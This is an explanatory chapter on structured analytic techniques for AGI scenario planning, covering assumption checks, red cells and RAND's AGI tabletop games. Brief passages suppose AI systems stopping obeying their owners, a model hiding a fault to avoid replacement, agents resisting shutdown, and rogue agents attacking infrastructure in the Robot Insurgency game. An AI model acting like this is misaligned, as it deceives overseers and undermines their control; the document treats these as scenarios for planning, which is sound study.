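Many AI scenarios rest on the claim that the first state to build AGI gains a lasting lead. A key assumptions check reveals at least seven assumptions behind this claim. The ratings below (solid, partly supported or unsupported) are judgements.

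| Hidden assumption | Rating | Evidence so far | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will know when a state has AGI | Unsupported | Studies use different tests, and CNAS warns that there may be no single moment | Two governments examine the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI |
| The state controls what its companies build | Partly supported | Governments can restrict or seize companies, but companies own today's best models | A leading company defies its government and keeps operating |
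| Rivals can't copy it quickly | Unsupported | The best downloadable Chinese model is about three months behind the best public American one, though laboratories hold back stronger models | A rival matches the first AGI within months |
| AGI speeds up its own improvement | Partly supported | AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, but chips may limit how far this goes | AI takes over most of the research and progress doesn't speed up |
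| The leader can quickly turn AGI into wealth and military power | Partly supported | Software spreads fast, but a chip factory takes years | Two years after AGI, the leader's economy and forces have barely changed |
| Rivals can't stop the leader | Unsupported | They could cut off supplies, sabotage data centres or threaten war | A rival's sabotage delays the leading project by a year |
| AGI does what its owner wants | Unsupported | Methods for controlling today's models are imperfect, and nobody has tried them on AGI | The leader's own systems stop following orders |

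None of the seven assumptions is solid, though that doesn't make the sentence false. To see which matter most, an analyst can suppose each is false and reread the sentence. For example, a state with AGI could still pull ahead if nobody recognised the AGI when it arrived, but the state would have no lead if the AGI didn't follow its owner's instructions.

Some assumptions can also replace others. If a leader's AI improves fast enough, a rival who copies last year's model is still far behind, so the leader may not need to prevent copying.

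When a claim depends on several assumptions at once, the chance that all of them hold can be much lower than the chance that any one does. Five independent assumptions that each have an 80 per cent chance of holding will all hold only about a third of the time. People who rate them one by one may feel fairly comfortable with each and not notice how much less likely they are to hold together.

"Lasting" should also be defined in years. America had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, which was long enough to affect diplomacy but too short to settle the rivalry. A better version would be "If AGI speeds up its own improvement, stays under control, and is put to use before rivals can copy or stop it, the first state to build it could lead for five years or more." These conditions show the ministry what to watch.

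Regional specialists might miss the last assumption in the table, and AI engineers might miss the one about sabotage, so the ministry could have each group write its own list of assumptions before the two groups meet.

### Planning around the assumptions

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. It starts from a plan, whereas a key assumptions check starts from a judgement. The steps below show how it would apply to the ministry's plan to train forty specialists and keep a weaker backup model.

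1. **Find the load-bearing assumptions.** These are the ones whose failure would force the ministry to change its plan. It assumes, for instance, that the backup model will find most of the weaknesses that the American one finds.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could break it during the life of the plan. "Our networks will still need checking in 2035" is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable. The assumption about the backup model is both, because attackers will have newer AI every few months.
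3. **Set signposts.** The ministry could run both models on the same test network every quarter and compare what they find.
4. **Choose shaping actions**, which help keep the assumption true. The ministry might pay a European developer to update the backup model regularly.
5. **Choose hedging actions**, which prepare for its failure. The ministry might rehearse disconnecting its most important networks and running basic services by hand.

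Shaping and hedging compete for money, and officials often prefer shaping because it lets them keep their current plan. A ministry that spends everything on better relations with Washington has no money left for hedging if Washington says no.

Awkward assumptions are the hardest to get onto the list of assumptions. Few officials will want to write "our closest ally will treat us fairly" in a document that the ally might read. An anonymous first round, as on a Delphi panel, would help.

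### Writing a signpost that can fail

Intelligence analysts often write poor signposts. Artner and colleagues found that most of the scenario papers in one sample they reviewed had no concrete indicators. Some indicators elsewhere were so general that they would probably have been hard to detect or measure.

"AI accelerates" has this fault. In almost any month, one official could point to an impressive new model and another to a delayed data centre, and neither would have to admit being wrong. A usable signpost for the assumption about copying would be:

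*On 31 December 2027, the best downloadable Chinese model is at least nine months behind the best publicly available American model, calculated from Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores.*

Sebastian Raschka based his three-month figure on scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. If the gap reaches nine months, the ministry should take the possibility of a lasting American lead more seriously. If it is still three months, that is evidence against the claim that rivals can't keep up. The ministry has to choose the threshold now, because by 2028 everyone will have a reason to prefer a different one.

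Even a precise measure can mislead. The measured gap would grow if Chinese developers stopped giving away their best models, even if their abilities had not changed, and it would shrink if American laboratories kept their best models private. The ministry should therefore also track China's closed models and how long American laboratories wait before releasing theirs. It should record which version of the benchmark it uses, who will do the calculation, and what will happen if the signpost appears.

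A signpost also has to be more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose officials give a scenario a 25 per cent chance, and think a certain event has a 60 per cent chance of happening in that scenario but only 20 per cent otherwise. If the event happens, the scenario's chance rises to 50 per cent:

(0.25 × 0.6) ÷ (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.50

If it doesn't happen, the scenario's chance falls to about 14 per cent. An event that is 95 per cent likely in every scenario, such as the release of a better model next year, would leave the scenario's chance at 25 per cent. Analysts who refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios can still ask whether they would also expect to see the signpost in other scenarios.

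The signpost also has to appear early enough to act on. A new clause in American export licences is easy to observe, but if it appears thirty days before a ban, it can't help the ministry decide whether to start training specialists, which takes three years. The ministry has to find a sign that appears three years ahead or start training without one.

Signposts for AGI cannot be based on past cases of it, because there are none, and better drafting cannot fix that. Artner and colleagues reviewed a CIA paper that drew its indicators of instability from statistical models and past cases, and they warned that precedents may not signal a sudden break. The ministry can at least test its signposts against events from 2024 to 2026 and drop any that would have raised a false alarm every few months.

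### Do the techniques work?

In the RAND review, Artner and colleagues examined 63 American intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, and 20 from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on selected subjects. They found signs of structured techniques, most often scenarios, in 18 of the papers. Analysts who used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. Those who didn't mostly assumed that current trends would continue, though many of their papers were still very good.

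This is encouraging but weak evidence. The reviewers judged quality themselves and did not check accuracy. An analyst who already wants to discuss several outcomes is also more likely to choose a scenario exercise, so the technique may not have caused the difference. The review also found that many National Intelligence Council papers listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternatives to them, which shows how a check can become a formality.

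Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, assessed twelve core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. It found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy, and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). When people used these techniques, meeting face to face made them less creative, and weighing the evidence seemed more important than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. A small experiment with 21 graduate students supported both findings.

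Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, a third of whom said they never used structured techniques. Training made more difference than time pressure to whether analysts used them. Those under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use the techniques, although analysts often complain that the techniques take too long.

#### The experiments on ACH

ACH is the most tested of these techniques. The analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a table and evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from –2 to +2. Only the negative ratings affect the result. Mandel and colleagues show that this can produce odd rankings. A hypothesis with four ratings of +2 and one of –2 ranks below one with three zeros, a +1 and a –1, because –2 is worse than –1.

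Researchers randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. One group learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) just before the task and had to use it, while the other could work as it liked. Both groups judged which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about the person. The correct probabilities for the four tribes, which the researchers could calculate, were 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

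| | ACH group | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in error could be due to chance, but the trial gives no sign that ACH made analysts more accurate. They became much better at spotting useful evidence, but their answers did not improve. Simple arithmetic did improve accuracy. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to total 100 per cent cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and then averaging the adjusted figures from all 50 analysts cut it to 9.

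Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) recall in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that 80 per cent of the analysts who were free to choose their method drew up a table similar to the ACH one, while most of the ACH group ignored the rule about counting only negative evidence. The trial therefore mainly compared formal instruction in ACH with what analysts do unprompted.

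Dhami and colleagues then tested the table itself on 161 university students and staff. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely only on confirming evidence, but people who saw them in columns, as ACH prescribes, were not. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show this bias, so there may have been little for ACH to correct.

Mandel and colleagues reject Coulthart's favourable verdict on ACH because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and had mixed results. Their own trial is stronger evidence on accuracy, though it used one artificial task and the analysts averaged little more than a year's experience.

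#### The critique and the replies

In 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made the broader criticism that most techniques try to correct a bias in one direction, usually overconfidence, without anyone checking which way the analysts lean. When Mandel and Alan Barnes examined more than 2,000 Canadian intelligence forecasts, they found that the analysts were underconfident. Warning such analysts about overconfidence could make them more so. The assumptions check above carries this risk, since a minister who sees "unsupported" four times may decide that nothing about AGI is worth planning for.

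Chang and colleagues also argued that the techniques can add noise, meaning random variation between judgements of the same facts. An ACH table with four hypotheses and twelve pieces of evidence needs 48 ratings, and its users may not agree on what "consistent" means. Two analysts might fill in the table quite differently, even though each finished table looks objective.

In defence of the techniques, Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a standard handbook, argue that a technique designed for a known weakness in human thinking has some face validity if it seems to work. Gustafson similarly argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that analysts work from partial signals, where intuition alone is prone to bias, and that the techniques exist to counter that bias. But people also expected ACH to work, so such expectations are weak evidence. A better defence is that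 most experiments test individuals, whereas agencies use the techniques to help groups share their reasoning and find out where they disagree.

The most relevant dispute for scenario work concerns two experiments that Tetlock published in 2005, in which writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson answer that the agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one. This defence is fair as long as nobody later asks the scenario writers for probabilities, but it means that supporters need a measure of success other than predictive accuracy.

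| Technique | What supports it |
|---|---|
| ACH | Several experiments, with mixed or disappointing results |
| Brainstorming | Coulthart's review, with a warning about working face to face |
| Scenarios | Reviewers' approval of some papers, and two experiments in which predictions got worse |
| Key assumptions check, "What If?" analysis, indicators | Mostly professional custom, plus reviewers' opinions of a few papers |
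| High-impact/low-probability analysis, cone of plausibility, assumption-based planning | Professional custom |

An assumptions check takes an afternoon, so the ministry can reasonably use one before there is proof that it works. The ministry could also run a small test, giving several teams the same AI scenario and three hours to work on it. Half the teams, chosen at random, would do a key assumptions check, while the others discussed the scenario however they liked. Outside experts, not knowing which teams had done the check, would then count the important assumptions each team had found and how many of them had led to a change in the plan.

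## Challenging the set: red cells and devil's advocates

The people who carry out a key assumptions check usually wrote the scenarios too. They may agree that an assumption is shaky and still leave it in every scenario because they all believe it. Defence organisations therefore sometimes appoint someone to argue with them.

### Three different jobs

A devil's advocate argues against the group's leading view, even if they privately agree with it. If the European ministry with the borrowed American model has concluded that Washington will keep sharing it, the advocate argues that Washington will stop. The role comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had an official make the case against each candidate for sainthood.

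A team playing the adversary might act as Beijing's planners and ask how they would respond to American chip controls. This is useful, and US Central Command has people who do it for its enemies in the Middle East, but Micah Zenko reported in *Red Team*, a Council on Foreign Relations talk about a book of the same name, that commanders did not find it very practical. The team can also share all of its own ministry's mistakes about itself. Zenko thought institutions found it harder to see their own blind spots than to imagine an enemy's thinking.

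A standing red cell is a small permanent unit that writes papers contradicting the mainstream analysis.

People use "red teaming" for all three, but *Forgotten ADF red teaming and alternative analysis*, published in The Forge, points out that many take it to mean only "thinking like the enemy". AI companies also use the term for attacking a model to find its flaws, so a minister who hears that a company has red-teamed its model shouldn't assume that anyone has questioned the company's plans.

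### The CIA Red Cell

American intelligence first tried to make devil's advocacy routine after failing to warn of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. William Colby, the new director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how the idea failed. In January 1974 a member of Colby's staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. The staff then interviewed senior managers, most of whom opposed making the role permanent. Some said the role pushed people into ever more extreme positions, because everyone knew they were acting. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that nobody had grounds to accept. The staff also noticed that managers preferred the options least likely to have any effect.

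The CIA made a more lasting attempt after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Around midnight on 12 September, its director, George Tenet, told two senior colleagues to set up a group that would make officials uncomfortable, according to an account on the blog Isegoria. The Red Cell started the next morning with six or seven people. None was an expert on terrorism, because experts are often the least likely to see other ways to frame their subject.

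Analysts in the CIA's Red Cell wrote three-page memos. One, "The View from Usama's Cave", speculated about what Osama bin Laden was thinking, so the analysts also did some reasoning from the adversary's point of view. A special stamp kept readers from mistaking the memos for the CIA's official judgement. Clement recalls in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that the cell later covered most regions and subjects, and that analysts from other agencies did tours in it.

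Philip Mudd, a senior counterterrorism official, didn't object to the memos but kept asking, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" This was much the same complaint as in 1974. Zenko believed the cell had real influence, but Richard Haass, a former State Department official who was interviewing him, suspected that the label made the cell easy to dismiss.

The British defence ministry's *Red Teaming Handbook* treats challenge as a skill for everyone. It defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking to help someone reach a better decision. The first part is for anyone with a problem to solve, and the second is for organisations considering a formal team. An annex covers red cells and includes a worked example of force field analysis, which lists the pressures for and against a change. Teaching everyone is cheaper than keeping a red cell,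 but people with their own deadlines may never find time to challenge anything.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this question in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four decided how much compensation an injured person should get. Participants sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, which let the researchers script every message they received. All the participants favoured a low award. Each learned that two of the others agreed. The third either agreed too, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used the same arguments.

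Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position than the other group did.

In the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. Some groups faced a sincere dissenter and others faced one of three devil's advocates: one whose real view was unknown, one known to disagree with the script, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three advocates. Knowing that the role had been assigned removed the benefit even when the advocate agreed with the script.

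*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a study of 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured.

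Older research is more favourable to devil's advocacy. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise more than twenty years of studies, in which groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that relied on expert advice without any conflict, as did groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, since a devil's advocate can be better than no conflict and still worse than someone who sincerely disagrees.

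Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a devil's advocate because there is no point in persuading someone who is playing a part. They can instead rehearse their own arguments and become more confident in them. In a scenario project, the exercise can do further damage because the team can then claim to have tested the assumption.

None of these experiments involved scenarios, and a group that produces more solutions does not necessarily produce more accurate ones. The "sincere" dissenter in Nemeth's second experiment was an accomplice typing from a script, so the difference came from what the group believed about that person. A ministry should therefore recruit critics who are already known to hold the contrary view. The economist on its invented Delphi panel, who thought AI wouldn't do most AI research until 2050, would be a better critic of a fast-progress scenario than a colleague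 assigned to argue against it.

### A procedure for an AI scenario set

Two public Red Cell memos that the Council on Foreign Relations recommends to students date from 2010, and deal with Afghanistan and terrorism. An analyst who wants to challenge a set of AI scenarios could adapt the approach like this:

1. **Find an assumption that every scenario shares.** Go through the results of the assumptions check and look for a scenario in which each assumption is false. If there isn't one, that assumption is a candidate.
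2. **Write the strongest case against it.** Someone who doubts the assumption should do this, in about three pages. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* uses a helpful format, a debate between a believer and a sceptic.
3. **Agree what evidence would decide.** Both sides should do this before they look for any more of it.
4. **Force an answer.** Within two weeks, the head of the project either changes the set or signs a refusal that gives a reason and a date for looking again.

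The last step tells officials like Mudd what they are supposed to do with the paper.

### "China is racing for AGI"

The ministry's first matrix had "which state leads" as an axis, which made Beijing a contestant in every scenario. Sullivan and Feldman treated China's participation as an open question, but many scenario sets assume it. Much American policy depends on the same assumption. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

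#### The case against

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices and to make their own chips, but are not aiming for AGI. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that China aims to integrate AI across 90 per cent of its economy by 2030.

The spending also doesn't look like a race. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

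Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the Five-Year Plan Beijing published in March 2026 refers only to "exploring" ways to develop AGI, and that the plan's summary doesn't mention AGI.

#### The case for

Qian also provides some of the best evidence for the other side. In 2017, Beijing's term for AGI could have meant general-purpose AI, but the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. In April 2025, a professor who works on AGI briefed the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping.

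Chinese companies are more open about their aims. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) has aimed for AGI since it was founded, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. It now wants its next model to be "fully self-training" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its new code.

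Analysts also can't infer much about a laboratory's work from the fact that it doesn't mention AGI. Qian describes a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai that feeds its AI agents' work back into their training, and says its system discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days. People in Silicon Valley would call this AI improving itself, but the laboratory presented it as support for the government's AI adoption policy.

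#### Weighing the two

Some of the evidence fits both cases. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2025) found that China backs robots both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI, so its support for them doesn't prove that Beijing cares more about factories than AGI. Low spending could reflect a shortage of chips and capital as much as a lack of ambition. Zhou's *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (2026) reported that in July a Chinese academic called AI a "knockout game" that China could not afford to lose. That sounds like racing, but the academic was urging China to overhaul its innovation system, which suggests that it hadn't yet done so.

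The sentence also combines two claims. There is strong evidence that some leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the evidence that the Chinese government puts AGI ahead of its other aims is weak, though it has grown during 2026. The two countries may also have different goals. Many Chinese researchers think that AGI will have to learn by acting in the physical world, which would take longer than the software-only route that American laboratories favour.

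The ministry could look for the following in 2027. The predictions are judgements.

| What to look at | If Beijing is racing for AGI | If Beijing mainly wants adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the best chips | One or two laboratories, to train models | Many companies, to run models for customers |
| The strongest Chinese models | Developers start keeping them secret | Developers keep giving them away |
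| Rival laboratories | The government makes them pool their research | They go on competing |
| New chip factories | More of them | More of them |
| Mentions of AGI in speeches | Possibly more | Possibly more |

The last two rows can't settle the question, although they are the easiest to observe. Chip allocation would be the most informative, but the ministry would probably need an intelligence agency's help to find out about it.

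#### The change or the refusal

The ministry could respond by adding a version of "The Waiting List", in which American laboratories are far ahead and allies wait months for new models. In the new version, Washington holds back its models from allies because it mistakenly believes China is racing, while Beijing is mostly selling cheap models and robots to everyone else. The forty specialists would then need to know how to check a Chinese model, and the ministry's diplomats would have a reason to share their evidence with Washington.

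If the head of planning decides to keep a challenged assumption, the record might read: "We are keeping the assumption, because preparing for a race that never happens is safer than being unprepared for one that does. Review on 30 June 2027." This reason is disputable, since governments can start a race by preparing for one. But because it is written down, the next analyst can see it and argue with it.

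### Three more assumptions to challenge

A red cell could challenge the assumption that AI developers obey their governments. Even in China, according to Qian, state-backed laboratories have stretched the official policy on AI adoption to justify research on AGI. A good test of the assumption would be how a leading developer responds to a costly order, such as one to stop training its best model. The ministry could add a scenario in which a developer publicly agrees to such an order but secretly continues training.

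**Capability turns into power.** In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official David Edelman argues that power comes from spreading AI through an economy, and that a model can ace every test without being used outside a laboratory. According to VandeHei, more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. But a few uses of AI, such as breaking into an enemy's networks, might not require it to spread. The ministry could add a scenario in which America has the best AI but most of the world uses China's.

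**AI systems stay tools.** VandeHei wrote in September that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about AI turning against the regime. But ten days earlier, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warn about. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, wrote that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. This doesn't show that AI will escape control, but a scenario set that omits the possibility is narrower than the debate in Beijing. Tests of whether AI agents accept being shut down mid-task would provide some evidence about whether AI systems stay tools. The scenario to add is one in which the ministry's own model hides a fault to avoid being replaced.

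### What critics need to be effective

Critics need to be independent of the people they criticise. Zenko warned that colleagues who work together every day can't suddenly start thinking differently, because they share the same habits and want to impress the same boss. Britain's defence ministry created a separate Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which advises the defence secretary directly (Modern Civil Service, *Skills wargaming and red teaming*, 2023).

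Outsiders can have an agenda too. In 1976, hardliners in the Ford administration who disliked the CIA's assessment of Soviet nuclear strength got a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to review the same intelligence. The panel reached a much more hardline conclusion. Whoever picks the critics can often predict what they will say, so the ministry should let someone outside the scenario team choose them and should publish the reasons for the choice.

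A set of scenarios becomes harder to change as the work goes on. One challenge should therefore come before the team chooses its axes, when a new idea takes an afternoon to add, and another when there is a full draft to criticise. A finished paper also has to reach its reader when there is a decision to make, so the CIA tries to time Red Cell papers to the president's schedule. Secrecy can prevent any challenge. According to Zenko, very few people saw President Obama's strategy against Islamic State before the speech announcing it in September 2014, and many of those who had to carry it out thought it would fail.

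Critics also need access to someone who can act on what they find. From 1995, a small red team at the Federal Aviation Administration repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. It reported the gaps to the agency, which did little to make the airlines close them. The ministry's critics should therefore report to the official who will sign off on each change or refusal.

Finally, critics need protection. Tenet wanted the Red Cell to annoy senior analysts, and it did annoy some of them. An analyst on a one-year tour may have to go back and work for those people. The ministry could have somebody outside the scenario team write the critics' performance reviews and agree their next jobs before they start. The people who wrote the original assumption also need some protection, or they will defend it to save their careers.

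## Using games to generate and test scenarios

Critics can tell the European ministry with the borrowed American model that it has misjudged Washington, but the ministry's writers still decide what Washington does next. In a game, another person plays Washington and may do something the writers never considered, like the player in DeWeerd's story who moved the British army to Colorado.

Analysts can use players' choices in a game to test a scenario they have already written or to generate a new one. Seminar games, also called tabletop exercises, suit testing because the designers write the crisis and the players discuss how to respond. Matrix games are better suited to generating scenarios, since the designers write only a starting position and the players create the events by arguing for them.

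### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In the early 1990s, RAND named a gaming method after *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched in 1983. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), a critical history of such exercises, describes how the method began. RAND used it to study first the spread of nuclear weapons and then cyberattacks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a game about a war with Iran around the year 2000, with Saudi Arabia under threat. Senior officials and people from the telecommunications industry played the game six times in five months while RAND revised it.

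Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain how the AGI version works:

1. Ten to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their post but don't imitate anyone who has held it.
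2. In turn 1, an expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months away, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response.
3. In turn 2, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players make new recommendations and look back at their earlier ones.
4. Some groups then work backward and ask what could have prevented the crisis.
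5. Note-takers record the issues that divided the players, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks, or written response plans, that they needed. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

Girven, a member of the RAND team, described the aim of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Each exercise takes two hours and the players don't have to prepare, so RAND can easily repeat it with different people. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players per run.

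RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in turn 1 don't change what happens in turn 2. Players who order a shutdown of the power grid never learn whether it would have worked. These exercises are hardly wargames by the British military's definition. Writing the turns in advance also means that every group faces nearly the same crisis, which makes their discussions easier to compare.

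### What the players did

#### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months in 2025. In the first turn, an unknown attacker launches a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's place in it |
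|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

Washington could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it for help with a rogue AI, so the players wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

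A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals. All four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also thought that Washington should set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis.

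Two groups discussed what to ask the public to do. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others pointed out that the country might need those machines to recover. Players in one group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks everyone was relying on to coordinate the response.

#### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game. In the game, American intelligence learns that Beijing has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks Washington for direct support.

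Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Players who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead favoured more aggressive action, which would have required Washington to bypass its normal procedures.

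This helps explain why officials who read the same intelligence might recommend opposite policies. But the exercise can't test whether China is racing for AGI, because China's decision to race is a premise of the briefing. Players could doubt that 12 months was realistic, but they were still discussing how to respond to a race.

#### Viral Uplift and Cyber Surprise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an accidentally released virus that AI helped create causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI was changing biological threats fundamentally or just making existing ones worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

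The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Players in an exercise about an ordinary pandemic would probably have asked for the same thing. That makes it a safer investment, because it would be useful even if the AI part of the scenario never happened.

Girven also named Cyber Surprise as one of the scenarios in the series.

#### The business and civil-society games

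*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 games that people from government, business and civil society played between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm safety nets. The study concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

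### What officials and others raised

The Robot Insurgency groups allow a limited comparison between officials and other players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The officials were spread very unevenly across the groups.

| Group | Current or former officials | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
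| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Group 4 consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 players in group 3 were junior analysts. Both groups wanted a way to shut down selected machines, a means of counterattack and a back channel to Beijing, so those requests don't seem to depend on experience in office. Smith and colleagues don't identify which groups discussed the public or noticed the communications problem, so readers can't compare officials and analysts on those points.

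*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government has funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 2, another developer releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, with few safeguards, which makes any influence the government has over FlowGPT's maker much less useful.

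The officials argued about whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed a threshold in advance. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They were also reluctant to act against a company that the state had publicly backed, since that meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset. The European ministry should consider this before it pays for a national model to replace the American one, because it would no longer depend on Washington but might find it harder to criticise its supplier.

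The European officials talked mostly about thresholds, evidence and coordination, while the mixed groups in the 26 economic games talked about jobs. The scenarios probably account for much of this difference, because the officials were given cyberattacks and the mixed groups an economic crisis. To find out how much of it comes from the players, RAND could give the same economic crisis to a group of finance officials and a group of employers and trade unionists, and report their answers separately.

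### A matrix game, one move at a time

Players in a matrix game take turns to change the world. Each turn has the same parts:

1. **Action.** A player says what their side does and what result it wants.
2. **Reasons for.** The player explains why it would work.
3. **Reasons against.** The other players explain why it might fail.
4. **Ruling.** An umpire decides which arguments are sound, and then either rules on the result or lets the player roll dice.

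The result becomes a fact in the game, and the next player has to act in the changed world.

Suppose the ministry starts a game from "The Waiting List", the scenario in which allies wait months for each new American model. One person plays the ministry, and others play the American supplier, Washington, Beijing and a hostile intelligence service.

The supplier's player announces that the company will install its newest model in a data centre in the ministry's country, through a local subsidiary, so that the ministry doesn't have to wait. The player argues that this would work because the company wants European customers, the data centre already has the chips, and Washington's rule covers sales to foreign governments but has no provision on subsidiaries. The other players argue that it might fail because Washington could punish the parent company and spies could steal the model from a less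 secure site.

The umpire accepts all five arguments, which leaves one net argument in favour. Under a common rule, the player rolls two dice, adds 1 for each net argument in favour or subtracts 1 for each net argument against, and succeeds with a total of 7 or more. An action with evenly matched arguments succeeds 58 per cent of the time, because 21 of the 36 possible rolls add up to at least 7. With one net argument in favour, the player needs a roll of only 6 or more, which raises the chance of success to 72 per cent (26 of the 36 rolls).

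| Net arguments | Lowest successful roll | Successful combinations out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against | 8 | 15 | 42% |
| None | 7 | 21 | 58% |
| One in favour | 6 | 26 | 72% |
| Two in favour | 5 | 30 | 83% |

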